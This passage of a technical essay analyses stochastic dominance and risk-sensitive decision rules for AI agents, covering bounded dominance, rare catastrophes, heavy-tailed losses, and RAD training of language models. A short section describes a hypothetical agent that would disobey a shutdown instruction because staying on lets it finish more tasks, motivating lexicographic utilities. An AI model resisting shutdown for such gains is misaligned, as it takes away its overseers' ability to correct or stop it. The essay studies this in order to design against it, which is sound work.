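An analyst can limit the thresholds unintentionally, since a computer can't check every one. Lakshmanan and colleagues check only those between the benchmark's worst and best outcomes, relying on an earlier result about second-order constraints. If the coin gamble were the benchmark, the sure 4 would pass that check at order 3. The limited check does no harm when the aim is the highest average, because the benchmark is always available and dominates itself. But if the aim is to minimise risk, the search could return an option with a lower average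 than the benchmark, which full dominance would rule out.

### Who is left in the group

Light and Perlroth work out whose agreement the bounded version represents. The usual signs of the derivatives still apply. In addition, each person's absolute risk aversion at outcome x must be at least

(n − 2)/(b − x),

where n is the order and b is the top of the interval. (They write the numerator as n − 1 because their n is the power, which is one below the order.) Apart from limiting cases, this is the largest group that gives the same rankings.

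The proof at order 3 is short. Each threshold function −(t − x)₊² with t no higher than b is flat at b, so anyone whose utility is a mixture of these functions gains nothing from a further unit there, and u′(b) = 0. Marginal utility at a lower outcome x is therefore the total amount by which it falls between x and b. For a prudent person, it falls fastest at the start of that stretch, at the rate −u″(x), so

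u′(x) ≤ (b − x) × (−u″(x)).

Dividing both sides by u′(x) × (b − x) gives the bound 1/(b − x). Conversely, setting x = b in the inequality forces u′(b) to be 0.

With an upper limit of 10, a member's risk aversion at order 3 must be at least 0.1 at an outcome of 0, 0.2 at 5, 1 at 9 and 10 at 9.9. This excludes the risk-neutral person, whose risk aversion is 0 everywhere, and the person with u(x) = x^0.9, whose risk aversion at 5 is only 0.02. They were the people who prevented the sure 4 from dominating, and raising the order of full dominance would never exclude them.

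The least risk-averse person who remains minimises the shortfall moment with a target of b. Light and Perlroth show that no other member puts a higher value on any gamble within the interval. A sure amount therefore dominates a gamble in the bounded sense exactly when an agent using the shortfall score with that target would accept it instead of the gamble.

They also give a recipe for turning an ordinary utility function into one that meets the bound. At order 3, it subtracts u′(b) from the utility of each unit. For u(x) = x^0.9 and a limit of 10, the result is

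v(x) = x^0.9 − 0.715x.

The expected value of v is the original expected utility minus 0.715 times the gamble's average. The original person preferred the coin gamble to the sure 4, but under v the sure 4 scores higher, 0.62 to 0.40, because the coin gamble has a higher average and so more is subtracted from it. The subtraction doesn't affect how two gambles with equal averages compare.

Light and Perlroth regard the group as a weakness of bounded dominance. Risk aversion that rises without limit near b is hard to justify, because b may just be the largest payoff that happens to be on offer. They argue that ordinary dominance is appealing because it rests on a few widely acceptable traits, and that the bounded version loses this appeal unless there is an economic or behavioural reason for the interval.

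### A separate endpoint

The proposed remedy is to separate b, the best possible outcome, from c, the point at which further gains stop mattering. If c is above b, the minimum risk aversion at outcome x becomes (n − 2)/(c − x) for order n, which stays finite at every outcome the gambles can produce. With c at 17, the minimum at an outcome of 10 is about 0.14 for order 3.

The revised order still checks thresholds up to b. At order 3 it adds one more check, at c. For a safer option X and an alternative Y with a higher average, the added check amounts to

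E[(b − Y)²] − E[(b − X)²] ≥ 2(c − b) × (E[Y] − E[X]).

The left side is how much X reduces the average squared shortfall from b. The right side is the loss of expected value, multiplied by a rate that depends on how far c lies above b. For the sure 4, the reduction is 50 − 36 = 14 and the loss of expected value is 1, so 14 must be at least 2(c − 10), which limits c to at most 17. Thresholds between b and c need no separate check, because the difference between the average squared shortfalls is linear in the threshold there and so can't be negative if it isn't negative at b or c.

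Light and Perlroth use the rule to compare a sure amount with a gamble between the two ends of the range. Suppose the gamble gives 0 with probability ¼ and 10 with probability ¾, so it averages 7.5. With c at 10, a sure 5 is enough to dominate the gamble at order 3. With c at 20, the sure amount must be at least 6.77, and as c rises without limit, the minimum approaches 7.5.

At order 4, the rule compares average cubed shortfalls. If X has the lower average, it is again enough to check thresholds up to b and then c itself. The sure 4 passes if c is at most about 29. At order 5 the limit is about 41, and each further order raises it by roughly 12.

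The fourth-order rule has an extra condition for the opposite case, in which X has the higher average but also the larger average squared shortfall from b. The difference in cubed shortfalls can then dip between b and c, and checking the two ends could miss the dip. Write M for X's advantage in expected value, S for its disadvantage in squared shortfall from b, and K for its advantage in cubed shortfall from b. If the low point of the dip lies between b and c, the condition is

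4 × M × K ≥ 3 × S².

An example from Wang and Wu, multiplied by 9 to make the outcomes whole numbers, meets this condition.

- **Gamble C** gives 2 with probability of about 0.899 and 9 otherwise.
- **Gamble D** gives 0 with probability ⅓ and 4 with probability ⅔.

C's average is about 0.04 higher than D's, its average squared shortfall from 9 is about 0.38 larger, and its average cubed shortfall is about 18 smaller. The left side of the condition is about 2.96 and the right side is about 0.43, so C dominates D at order 4 wherever c lies.

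Light and Perlroth also use the bound to study saving. Suppose someone has 7 now, earns no interest on savings, and is certain to receive an income of 4 next period. Replacing that income with the coin gamble raises its expected value by 1, which is a reason to save less, but also makes it risky, which is a reason for a prudent person to save more. The most they could consume next period is 17. If they are risk averse, prudent and temperate, and their prudence (measured by −u‴/u″) is at least 1/(17 − z) at every consumption level z, they will save at least as much as before. The result depends on the sure 4 dominating the coin gamble at order 3 up to a threshold of 17, which it only just does.

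### Conflicting definitions

Wang and Wu, in their work on the reference interval, identify two common definitions of dominance at a given order among economists. The first, which we have used so far, checks every threshold. The second, which W. H. Jean proposed in 1980, checks thresholds up to b and also requires X to do at least as well as Y on the shortfall moments of every lower power at b.

Under Jean's definition, an option never dominates one with a higher average, because the condition for the first power compares the averages. The sure 4 does not dominate the coin gamble under either of these definitions. It does so only under Fishburn's bounded version, which has no extra conditions at the upper end of the payoff range.

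From order 4 onwards, Jean's definition still depends on the choice of interval. Gamble C dominates gamble D at order 4 when every threshold counts. But on an interval from 0 to 9, Jean's definition leaves them unranked, because C's average squared shortfall from 9 is 44.05 and D's is 43.67. On an interval from 0 to 18, C dominates, because its average squared shortfall from 18 is 238.31 and D's is 238.67. The result changes at an upper limit of about 13.6, although neither gamble can yield more than 9.

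| | Every threshold | Jean's interval version | Fishburn's bounded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a lower average dominate? | No | No | Yes, from order 3 |
| Effect of raising the upper limit above the best outcome | No limit to raise | Ranks more pairs, from order 4 | Ranks fewer pairs, from order 3 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions as the limit rises. In Fishburn's version, a higher limit adds thresholds at which a gamble can fail. In Jean's version, it makes the conditions at the top easier to meet, because a higher average counts for more when shortfalls are measured from further away.

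The exact width of the interval matters even when the interval is very wide. Wang and Wu imagine two analysts who use Jean's version at order 4 to compare stocks with returns between −100% and 100%. One sets the upper limit at 1,000% and the other at 2,000%. The second may find that one stock dominates the other when the first does not. Wang and Wu prove that for any two upper limits, some pair of gambles is ranked only under the higher one.

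Specifying an AI agent's risk rule therefore requires both the order and the definition of dominance. Two developers could both build agents that respect "fourth-order dominance" but use different definitions, and only one of the agents might be allowed to give up expected value for safety.

### The order and the limit together

With Fishburn's version, the loss from caution is the most expected value an agent can give up by choosing a sure amount that dominates the gamble. For the coin gamble, whose expected value is 5, the loss is 5 minus the smallest such amount.

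| Order | Limit 10 | Limit 17 | Limit 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.07 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.94 | 1.80 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 11 | 4.33 | 3.86 | 1.14 | 0 |

An agent at order 11 with a limit of 100 gives up about as much expected value for safety as an agent at order 3 with a limit of 17. An agent using the shortfall score gives up the same amount if the score's target equals the limit. However, the score also ranks the coin gamble above any smaller sure amount, while bounded dominance leaves those pairs unranked.

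When the limit is well above the possible outcomes, the price is approximately

(n − 2) × variance / (2 × (limit − mean)).

The coin gamble has a variance of 25, so at order 3 with a limit of 100 the formula gives an expected-value loss of 25/190, or about 0.13. Going from order 3 to order 4 doubles this loss, and doubling the distance from the mean to the limit halves it. Doubling the stakes quadruples the variance, so it also roughly quadruples the loss if the limit stays far away.

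*Interval-based stochastic dominance*, which applies the idea to investment portfolios, also uses a second setting. This is a reference point that moves the relation gradually from one order to the next, so the order alone doesn't determine the ranking.

Light and Perlroth interpret the limit c as the point of satiation, beyond which more is worth nothing. That may be reasonable for an agent with a bounded task, such as filling a warehouse of known capacity. Such a point is much harder to name for an agent that manages investments or runs a research programme, which makes c hard to choose. Any finite limit also makes the agent give up some expected value on gambles with payoffs well below it, and by the argument from repetition, these losses would probably add up over many independent choices.

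A developer might instead set the limit automatically at the best outcome on offer, but a limit that changes with the options makes rankings unstable, as a moving target does. If someone offers a third option alongside the sure 4 and the coin gamble, a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of paying 20, the limit rises from 10 to 20 and the sure 4 no longer dominates the coin gamble at order 3.

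## Rare catastrophes

The coin gamble goes badly half the time. Many of an AI agent's options almost always go well but very occasionally end in disaster. A rule that is cautious about the coin gamble may not be cautious about these options.

Suppose an agent can do nothing and get 0, or act and gain 1, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing L instead. The expected value of acting is 0.999999 − L/1,000,000, so a risk-neutral agent acts whenever L is below 999,999.

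### The left-tail condition

A gamble can dominate another only if its worst possible outcome is no worse than the other's. This left-tail condition holds at every order, and we can prove it for the example using a single threshold, halfway between −L and 0. Staying put never falls short of this threshold. Acting falls short by L/2 one time in a million, so its shortfall moment at order n is (L/2)ⁿ⁻¹/1,000,000. Dominance requires this moment to be no larger than the moment for staying put, which is 0, so acting does not dominate at any order, however small the loss.

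Going to infinite order doesn't help. Adding L to every outcome ensures that none is negative. The exponential average for acting is then always above one in a million. The average for staying put is exp(−zL), which drops below one in a million once z exceeds about 13.8/L, so anyone with a higher z would rather stay put.

Such people can have very odd preferences. *Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization* (Hu and Stepanyan, 2018) gives the utility function u(x) = (x/2)^(1/1000) for outcomes between $0 and $2. Its successive derivatives alternate in sign, so it belongs to the group for every order. A sure penny has a utility of about 0.995 and a 99% chance of $2 has an expected utility of 0.99, so a person with this utility function would choose the penny.

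Staying put can't dominate at first order, because acting might yield 1. From order 2 onwards it dominates exactly when L is at least 999,999. Below that, acting has the higher average, which rules dominance out. At that point the two averages are equal and acting has the larger average shortfall at every threshold between −L and 1. For any L between 0 and 999,999, the pair is unranked at order 2 and at order 200 alike. (With Tarsney's background uncertainty included, at the scale of about 167 used earlier, acting does dominate at first order for losses up to about 1,450.)

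This makes dominance awkward as a safety rule. If an agent may leave a safe default only for an option that dominates it, the agent never acts. But an agent allowed to take any undominated option could risk losing 999,998 to gain 1.

### What the scores tolerate

The order-based scores do rank the pair, so each of them implies a largest loss at which the agent will still act.

Under rank weighting, the score at order n is the expected minimum of k = n − 1 draws. The bottom fraction q of cases gets a total weight of 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which is never more than kq. With ten draws, or order 11, a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of about one in 100,000, so the largest loss the agent will risk for a gain of 1 falls only from about 1,000,000 to about 100,000. This agent would give up the coin gamble for a sure 0.02, yet it would accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing 99,000 for a gain of 1.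 The developer would need an order of about 693,000 to make it refuse a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1 for the same gain.

CVaR has the same kind of upper limit. If it averages the worst 1% of cases, it multiplies a small probability by 100, so the agent tolerates losses up to 9,999.

The shortfall score responds much more strongly because it raises the size of the loss to a power. With a target of 1, staying put always falls short by 1, so its shortfall moment is 1 at every order. Acting has a moment of (1 + L)ⁿ⁻¹/1,000,000. The agent acts if this is at most 1, so it accepts possible losses of up to 999 at order 3, 99 at order 4 and 9 at order 7. A higher target again weakens the effect. With a target of 100, the limit at order 3 is about 14,000.

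The table gives the largest tolerated loss at two probabilities. It also includes exponential utility and the mix of average and worst outcome that Wang and Wu's theorem allows.

| Rule | One-in-a-million chance of loss | One-in-a-billion chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 999,999 | About 1 billion |
| Rank weighting, order 11 | About 100,000 | About 100 million |
| Shortfalls below 1, order 3 | 999 | About 31,600 |
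| Shortfalls below 1, order 4 | 99 | 999 |
| Shortfalls below 1, order 7 | 9 | About 31 |
| Exponential utility, z = 1 | About 13 | About 20 |
| 90% average, 10% worst outcome | About 9 | About 9 |

In every row but the last, the tolerated loss keeps growing as the probability falls, so the agent will accept a loss of any size if it is unlikely enough. With the shortfall score, the agent acts whenever the probability is at most 1/(1 + L)ⁿ⁻¹, a threshold that falls as the order n rises but never reaches zero. For a loss L of a million, the threshold is about one in a trillion at order 3 and about one in 10³⁶ at order 7.

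Whether this is a fault depends on the loss. People drive to the shops despite a small chance of killing someone, and few would call that irrational. Expected utility theory implies the same willingness because it assumes that preferences don't jump as probabilities change. The objection is stronger for losses that nobody should risk for an ordinary gain, however small the probability, if such losses exist.

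The mix in the last row does jump, because its weight on the worst outcome is fixed. An agent using it turns down a gain of 1 if there is any chance of losing 10.

As the order rises without limit, both order-based scores approach the value of the worst possible outcome. The agent then rejects any action that could leave it even a cent worse off than doing nothing. Since almost any action conceivably could, the agent almost never acts.

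Comparing worst outcomes fails in a different way when doing nothing is also risky. If acting and doing nothing could both end in the same disaster, the rule ranks them equally, even if one is a million times more likely to cause it. A very high but finite order of the shortfall score would favour the option with the smaller chance of disaster, almost regardless of what else the options offer.

### Heavy-tailed losses

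So far L has been a known number. The size of a real catastrophe is uncertain, and for many kinds of loss the chance of exceeding x falls only as a power of x. The Pareto distribution is the standard model:

P(loss > x) = (θ/x)^α for x ≥ θ,

where θ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A lower tail index means a heavier tail. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, note that the nth moment of this distribution is infinite exactly when α is n or less. Order n of the shortfall score uses the power n − 1, so it needs a tail index above n − 1.

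A tail index of 1.5 therefore rules out order 3. With θ = 1, losses up to a size M contribute

∫ x² × 1.5x^(−2.5) dx = 3(√M − 1)

to the average squared loss, where the integral runs from 1 to M. This grows without limit as M rises, although the average loss is only 3.

Now suppose the one-in-a-million loss in the example follows this distribution. A risk-neutral agent acts, since the expected loss is 0.000003. An agent using the shortfall score at order 3 refuses, and would refuse at any probability above zero, because even a trillionth of an infinite moment is infinite. This is the opposite of the problem with a fixed loss, which the agent would accept at any size if the probability were low enough. The agent also can't tell a one-in-a-trillion chance of the loss from a 50% chance, because both give an infinite score.

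Measured tail indices are often this low or lower. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear power accidents. Pandemic deaths also have an index below 1. When the index is 1 or below, even the mean is infinite, so order 2 fails as well. Financial returns have thinner tails, typically with a finite mean but an infinite fourth or fifth moment, which rules out orders from 5 or 6 upwards.

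Losses can be capped, since there is only so much money in the world, and a cap makes every moment finite. But the cap then largely determines the score. In the example, raising the cap from a million to 100 million raises the average squared loss from about 4,000 to about 40,000, while the average loss stays at about 3. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or even misleading results. They also point out that moments calculated from a sample are always finite, so a developer who estimates an order-3 score from data will always get a number, even if there is no finite true value for it to approach.

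Rank weighting needs only a finite average, so it can still score heavy-tailed losses. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* presents this as an advantage of inverse stochastic dominance. For example, when losses have a tail index of 1.5 and an average of 3, the expected worst of ten losses is about 12.6. However, the rank-weighted score barely reacts to rare losses.

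Infinite averages also undermine the argument from repetition, which relied on independent gambles averaging out. *Stochastic dominance for linear combinations of infinite-mean risks* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a broad class of such losses, including Pareto losses with a tail index of 1 or less, spreading the same total exposure more evenly across them makes the total loss more likely to exceed any given threshold. For example, if Pareto losses have a tail index of 1 and a minimum of 1, a single loss exceeds 10 with probability 10%, while the average of two independent losses exceeds 10 with probability 11.5%. By first-order dominance, anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore put the whole exposure in a single loss.

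### Events missing from the model

All of these scores take the probabilities as given, but an agent that estimates them by simulation may never see the catastrophe. In 100,000 simulated runs, the chance of missing a one-in-a-million event is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. If the event is missed, every run ends with a gain of 1, so acting appears to dominate staying put at first order. The agent then acts at order 3, at order 101 and even if it looks only at the worst simulated outcome, because no rule can give weight to an outcome that never occurred in the runs.

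In the other 10% of cases, the loss usually turns up once, and the agent overestimates its probability tenfold. The agent needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once, and only if the simulator can produce it. More runs won't reveal a failure that the designers never thought to include in the simulator.

Statisticians meet a version of this problem when they test for dominance. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, start from the hypothesis that one distribution does not dominate the other, so rejecting it establishes dominance. They show that if the distributions are continuous in the tails, no sample can justify rejecting that hypothesis over the full range of outcomes.

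The reason is that the test statistic divides the gap between the two cumulative distributions at each threshold by the gap's standard error. At the lowest observation, the gap comes from a single data point, and its standard error is about as large as the gap. The ratio is therefore about 1 however large the sample is, while significance at the usual 5% level requires about 1.64. Davidson and Duclos therefore test for dominance only over a restricted range that leaves out the tails. They developed the method partly for comparing incomes and poverty, where there are ethical reasons to focus on a limited range, but for catastrophes the tail is the part that matters.

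### Almost stochastic dominance

Even a tiny chance of a slightly worse outcome can block dominance, and an obvious remedy is to tolerate small violations. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, introduced such a rule, called almost stochastic dominance. They motivate it with a choice between a sure dollar and a 99% chance of a million dollars. Neither dominates, because someone whose utility stops rising at one dollar would take the dollar. Leshno and Levy expect every actual person to take the chance of a million, so they exclude "extreme" utility functions like this one.

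Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, state the first-order rule with a parameter γ between 0 and 1. Their rule uses the same quantile gaps that Chittepu and colleagues add up. X almost dominates Y if the total of the gaps where X is worse is at most γ times the total where X is better. Setting γ to 0 gives full first-order dominance, and setting it to 1 compares averages. The rule requires agreement among everyone whose marginal utility stays between γ and 1, so that a unit at one outcome level never matters more than 1/γ times as much as a unit at another.

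When acting is compared with staying put, the two totals are L/1,000,000 and 0.999999. If γ is 0.01, acting almost dominates for losses up to about 10,000, and staying put almost dominates for losses of about 100 million or more. For losses in between, neither option ranks above the other.

The rule is transitive, whereas Müller and Wiesel show that some rival versions that square the gaps are not. It is also robust, so a small error in an estimated distribution changes the required γ only slightly. If a model omits a one-in-a-million loss of 10,000, acting looks like a sure gain of 1 with a γ of 0, when the correct γ is 0.01. But if the omitted loss is 500,000, the correct γ is 0.5, and only someone who already suspects such a loss can know how far off the estimate might be.

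The rule gives no special weight to catastrophes. It counts a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000 and a 1% chance of losing 1 as the same violation, 0.01. With γ at 0.01, the rule excludes someone who minds each unit lost 1,000 times as much as they value each unit gained, and who would refuse to act at L = 10,000. Caring a thousand times more about losses that could be ruinous is much harder to dismiss as extreme than seeing no difference between a dollar and a million.

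Higher-order versions put more weight on the size of the loss. Leshno and Levy proposed one for the second order, but Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, found a counterexample to their theorem:

- **Gamble E** gives 2 with probability ¾ and 5 with probability ¼.
- **Gamble F** gives 1 with probability ¼ and 3 with probability ¾.

Leshno and Levy's measure puts the violation at a fifth of the total area when E is compared with F. Tzeng and colleagues constructed an example of a risk-averse person who belongs to the group for that level of tolerance but prefers F. Their corrected rule instead measures the area between the S₂ curves, which puts the violation at three-eighths. It still requires the dominating gamble to have at least as high an average. They extended the rule to higher orders in the same way.

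In the running example, the corrected second-order rule lowers the largest tolerated loss from about 10,000 to about 100, if the tolerance is again 1% and the range of outcomes ends at 1. This limit also depends on where the range ends. Extending the range to 2 raises the limit to about 170, and if the range is wide enough, any option with a higher average almost dominates. Above the best outcome, the S₂ curves stay apart by the difference in averages, so the favourable area keeps growing as the range is extended.

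The tolerance is also hard to set. Leshno and Levy say it is subjective and suggest finding it by experiment, for instance by raising a gamble's best prize until 95% of subjects choose the gamble. A tolerance measured with modest prizes may be a poor guide to decisions about disasters.

Other versions restrict the group more directly. Liu and Meyer (2025), in *Almost stochastic dominance*, put upper and lower bounds on risk aversion. If absolute risk aversion can be at most 1, everyone left in the group would act for losses up to about 13, as in the exponential row of the table. If it can be at most 0.1, the limit is about 115. Such a bound makes the tolerated loss easy to calculate, but someone has to decide how much risk aversion to allow.

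Hu and Stepanyan keep only utility functions close to a reference function that represents the decision-maker. They measure how far from the reference the set can extend while every function in it still ranks the same option higher. With √(x/2) as the reference, the 99% chance of $2 beats the sure penny up to a distance of 0.398, but a 90% chance does so only up to 0.069. This method accounts for the individual's attitude to risk, but it requires a utility function, which dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

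All these remedies exclude the people who object most strongly to rare losses. *When risk defies order* (2025) notes that the approach Leshno and Levy began also adds people who are risk-loving over some ranges. Excluding the strongest objections may suit an investor who wants fewer unranked pairs, but those objections may be the ones that matter most for an agent that could cause a catastrophe.

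### Strict priority for catastrophe

The opposite remedy is to refuse any trade between catastrophe and ordinary gains. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* for an agent that should shut down when told to. A non-Archimedean utility lets one consideration be infinitely more important than another.

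An ordinary utility function could instead give the agent a bonus for obeying, on top of the utility of its task. The bonus has to exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying. That gain grows with the number of tasks the agent could finish if it stayed on, so no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus would give every obedient plan infinite utility, so the agent couldn't tell a good obedient plan from a bad one.

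Benavoli and colleagues avoid this with a lexicographic utility, which is an ordered list of numbers. The agent compares options on obedience first and considers the task only if they tie. No number of tasks can outweigh the shutdown instruction, and the agent still picks the most useful of the obedient plans.

In the running example, such an agent would compare the chances of catastrophe first and use the expected gain only to break ties. It would refuse to act whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a million or one in 10³⁰. Exact ties between small probabilities are rare, so the expected gain would hardly ever matter. Given one action with a 1.0-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and another with a 1.1-in-a-million chance, the agent would take the safer one even if the other would cure a disease.

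Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that puts "do not kill" strictly first might refuse to take the car to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some chance of killing someone. They consider a shutdown instruction easier to rank first because its meaning is fairly clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

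Strict priority is workable in the model because the agent chooses directly whether to obey, so many plans tie exactly on obedience. If ordinary actions had a small chance of accidentally disabling the shutdown mechanism, and the agent took that chance into account, the ties would disappear and the agent would again be unable to do much.

A developer could restore the ties by treating any chance of catastrophe below a threshold as zero. The agent would then ignore the size of any loss less likely than the threshold. It could also accumulate risk over many actions. With a threshold just above one in a million, it could take a million actions that each carry a one-in-a-million risk, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. The developer could prevent this by also limiting the total risk over the agent's deployment. A 1% limit would allow about 10,000 such actions.

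Both kinds of limit depend on knowing the probabilities. Showing that an action's chance of catastrophe is below one in a million would again take about three million trials without a failure.

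## Training language models with dominance constraints

A developer can apply a risk rule from outside an AI model, by scoring the options and overriding the model's choice, or can train the model to behave more cautiously. Training adjusts the model in small steps, so it requires a measure that reflects small improvements, such as average reward or cost. Dominance is instead a yes-or-no condition that must hold at every threshold, so a model that misses it at one threshold fails the whole condition.

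### From every threshold to a few

Most of the thresholds are redundant. As the threshold rises, a gamble's average squared shortfall grows at a rate of twice its average shortfall. The gap between two gambles' average squared shortfalls can therefore peak only where their average shortfalls are equal.

The gambles X and Y used to introduce third-order dominance have equal average shortfalls at a threshold of 1.5 and at every threshold from 3 upwards. Y has the smaller average squared shortfall at 1.5, and their average squared shortfalls are equal from 3 upwards. These comparisons are enough to show that Y dominates X at order 3.

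Lakshmanan and colleagues prove a general version of this test and use it to choose portfolios that dominate a benchmark. On 22 years of returns for eight assets, their method found the same second-order portfolio as two established methods, using three constraints where the others needed 506 and 550. At third order, it used three constraints where an earlier approximation used 508, and the average returns were almost identical. The test points depend on the portfolio, so the algorithm has to solve for both together.

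The published test is missing a check. The sure 4 and the coin gamble have equal average shortfalls only at a threshold of 8, where the sure 4 has the smaller average squared shortfall. The sure 4 therefore passes at order 3, although it does not dominate the gamble. Adding a comparison of the two options' average payoffs corrects this error.

### Learning the constraint from samples

A language model has no list of 22 scenarios, so a developer can only sample its responses. The older methods work poorly on large samples because their memory use grows with the square of the sample size and their computing time with the cube. Dai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, reduce both to roughly linear growth.

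Their method alternates between two steps. The first draws a batch of outcomes from both the current candidate and the benchmark, and finds the thresholds at which the candidate does worse. The second adjusts the candidate to do better at those thresholds. At order 2, each threshold corresponds to a risk-averse person whose utility is flat beyond it, so the first step finds people who would still prefer the benchmark, and the second raises their expected utility from the candidate.

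On the same eight assets, the method matched the exact second-order solution. At first order, it came within 0.19% of the best average return but broke the dominance condition at about 5% of thresholds. The first-order constraint was so strict that the best portfolio had an average return of 10.65%, no more than the benchmark. Dai and colleagues derive a version for higher orders that uses a neural network to represent the objectors' utility functions, but they test only orders 1 and 2.

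*Beyond Expectations* builds on this method but replaces the fixed benchmark with the improved model from each round. Training stops when the search finds no model that beats the current one by a set margin. The key calculation can be solved exactly up to order 3 but needs approximations from order 4. The method checks thresholds only within a fixed interval, so from order 3 it can favour an option with a lower average, as Fishburn's bounded version can.

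One test uses a small grid world in which an agent walks to a goal past a cliff and sometimes slips in a random direction. The short route runs along the edge, and a detour avoids it. The settings gave both routes similar average rewards. Standard training and second-order training each produced an agent with an average reward of about 0.48, but the second-order agent fell off the cliff less often.

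Other work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, has used first-order dominance for different purposes. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, use it when the user's utility function is unknown during training. Their algorithm learns a set of undominated policies, and the user picks one later. It is meant for choices made only once, such as a town deciding between a gas plant and battery storage, where a good average over many repetitions is of little use. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers an expert's goals from the expert's behaviour, finds first-order dominance too hard to enforce directly and penalises violations instead.

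### How RAD works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and training shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns two scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. It raises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, and it penalizes drifting too far from the starting model.

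An average cost can hide rare but very harmful responses. Chittepu and colleagues therefore replace the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs, in a method they call Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). With Q as the quantile function of each model's costs, RAD requires

∫ (Q_start(q) − Q_new(q))₊ dq ≥ κ,

where κ is the improvement that the developer demands. The left side adds up the amounts by which the new model is cheaper than the starting model, and counts nothing where it is costlier. If the starting model's responses all cost 0 and the new model's all cost −10, the one-sided gap is 10.

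Training requires calculating how this gap responds to small changes in the model. RAD does this with optimal transport, the problem of rearranging one distribution into another with the least total movement. If moving a unit of probability from cost x to cost y counts as (y − x)₊ of movement, the least total movement needed to turn the new model's cost distribution into the starting model's equals the one-sided gap. Melnyk and colleagues had used the same equivalence in 2024 to align language models, applying dominance to rewards instead of costs. RAD adds a small term that favours spread-out rearrangements, so that the solution changes smoothly as the costs change, and computes the solution with Sinkhorn iteration, a short loop of repeated rescaling.

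Training adds a bonus to each response's helpfulness reward. A response earns a credit at every quantile where the new model already has a lower cost than the starting model, provided the response's cost is no higher than the new model's cost at that quantile. Training makes responses with a high total reward more likely. A multiplier on the bonus rises while the gap is below κ and falls once the gap exceeds κ.

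This bonus uses an approximation that weakens the penalty on severe harms. The exact gradient would divide each credit by the density of costs at that quantile. Very high costs are rare, so the density there is low and dividing by it would push harder on them. Chittepu and colleagues leave the density out because they don't know it. Apart from the smoothing, the bonus then depends only on a response's rank, so the highest-cost response in a batch loses the same bonus whether its cost is 20 or 2,000.

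### Weights that act like an order

RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others, by multiplying the gap at each q by a weight w(q). The weights average 1. Uniform weights give the plain version, and weights concentrated on the costliest responses make the training more cautious. One of the options is the power weighting,

w(q) = (1 + λ)q^λ.

With k = 1 + λ, this is kqᵏ⁻¹, the form of rank weighting for costs. Since the rank score at order n uses n − 1 draws, λ corresponds to order λ + 2. Uniform weights (λ = 0) match order 2. The paper's separate "linear" weights (2q) match order 3, and the power weights in its experiments (λ = 2) match order 4.

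A higher λ shifts the training pressure towards lowering the cost of high-cost responses. Suppose the new model has a lower cost at every quantile. With uniform weights, a response at the 10th percentile of cost earns a bonus of 0.9, one at the median earns 0.5 and one at the 90th percentile earns 0.1, before the multiplier. With λ at 2, the three bonuses are 0.999, 0.875 and 0.271. Lowering the cost of an already low-cost response then adds little to the bonus, while bringing a high-cost response down to a moderate cost adds more.

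λ weights quantiles by rank, so the order it imitates is an inverse order. The underlying dominance condition stays at first order whatever the value of λ. As long as the weights are positive, a new model has no weighted gap in the wrong direction only if its cost is no higher than the old model's at every quantile. Raising the order of the constraint itself would make it easier to satisfy, which is the opposite of the effect of raising λ.

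### The experiment

Chittepu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with three billion parameters, to follow instructions. They then trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. RAD had to achieve a gap of 10. Safe RLHF had to bring the average cost down to −10, a comparable demand because the starting model's average cost was about 0. They ran each method three times with different random seeds.

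They tested seven weightings. CVaR weights cover only the 10% of responses with the highest costs, and VaR (value at risk) weights concentrate on the 90th percentile of cost. The exponential weights rise gradually with cost, as do the Wang weights, which come from insurance pricing.

The first results come from the BeaverTails test prompts, where the trained cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe and the trained reward model scored their helpfulness. The others come from HarmBench, which none of the models had trained on and which contains prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. For these prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked the less harmful response in each pair.

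| Weights | Matching order | Safe responses, with spread across seeds | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% | Similar |
| Linear | 3 | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% | Lower |
| Power, λ = 2 | 4 | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% | Similar |
| Exponential | None | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% | Similar |
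| Wang | None | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% | Similar |
| CVaR | None | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% | Lower |
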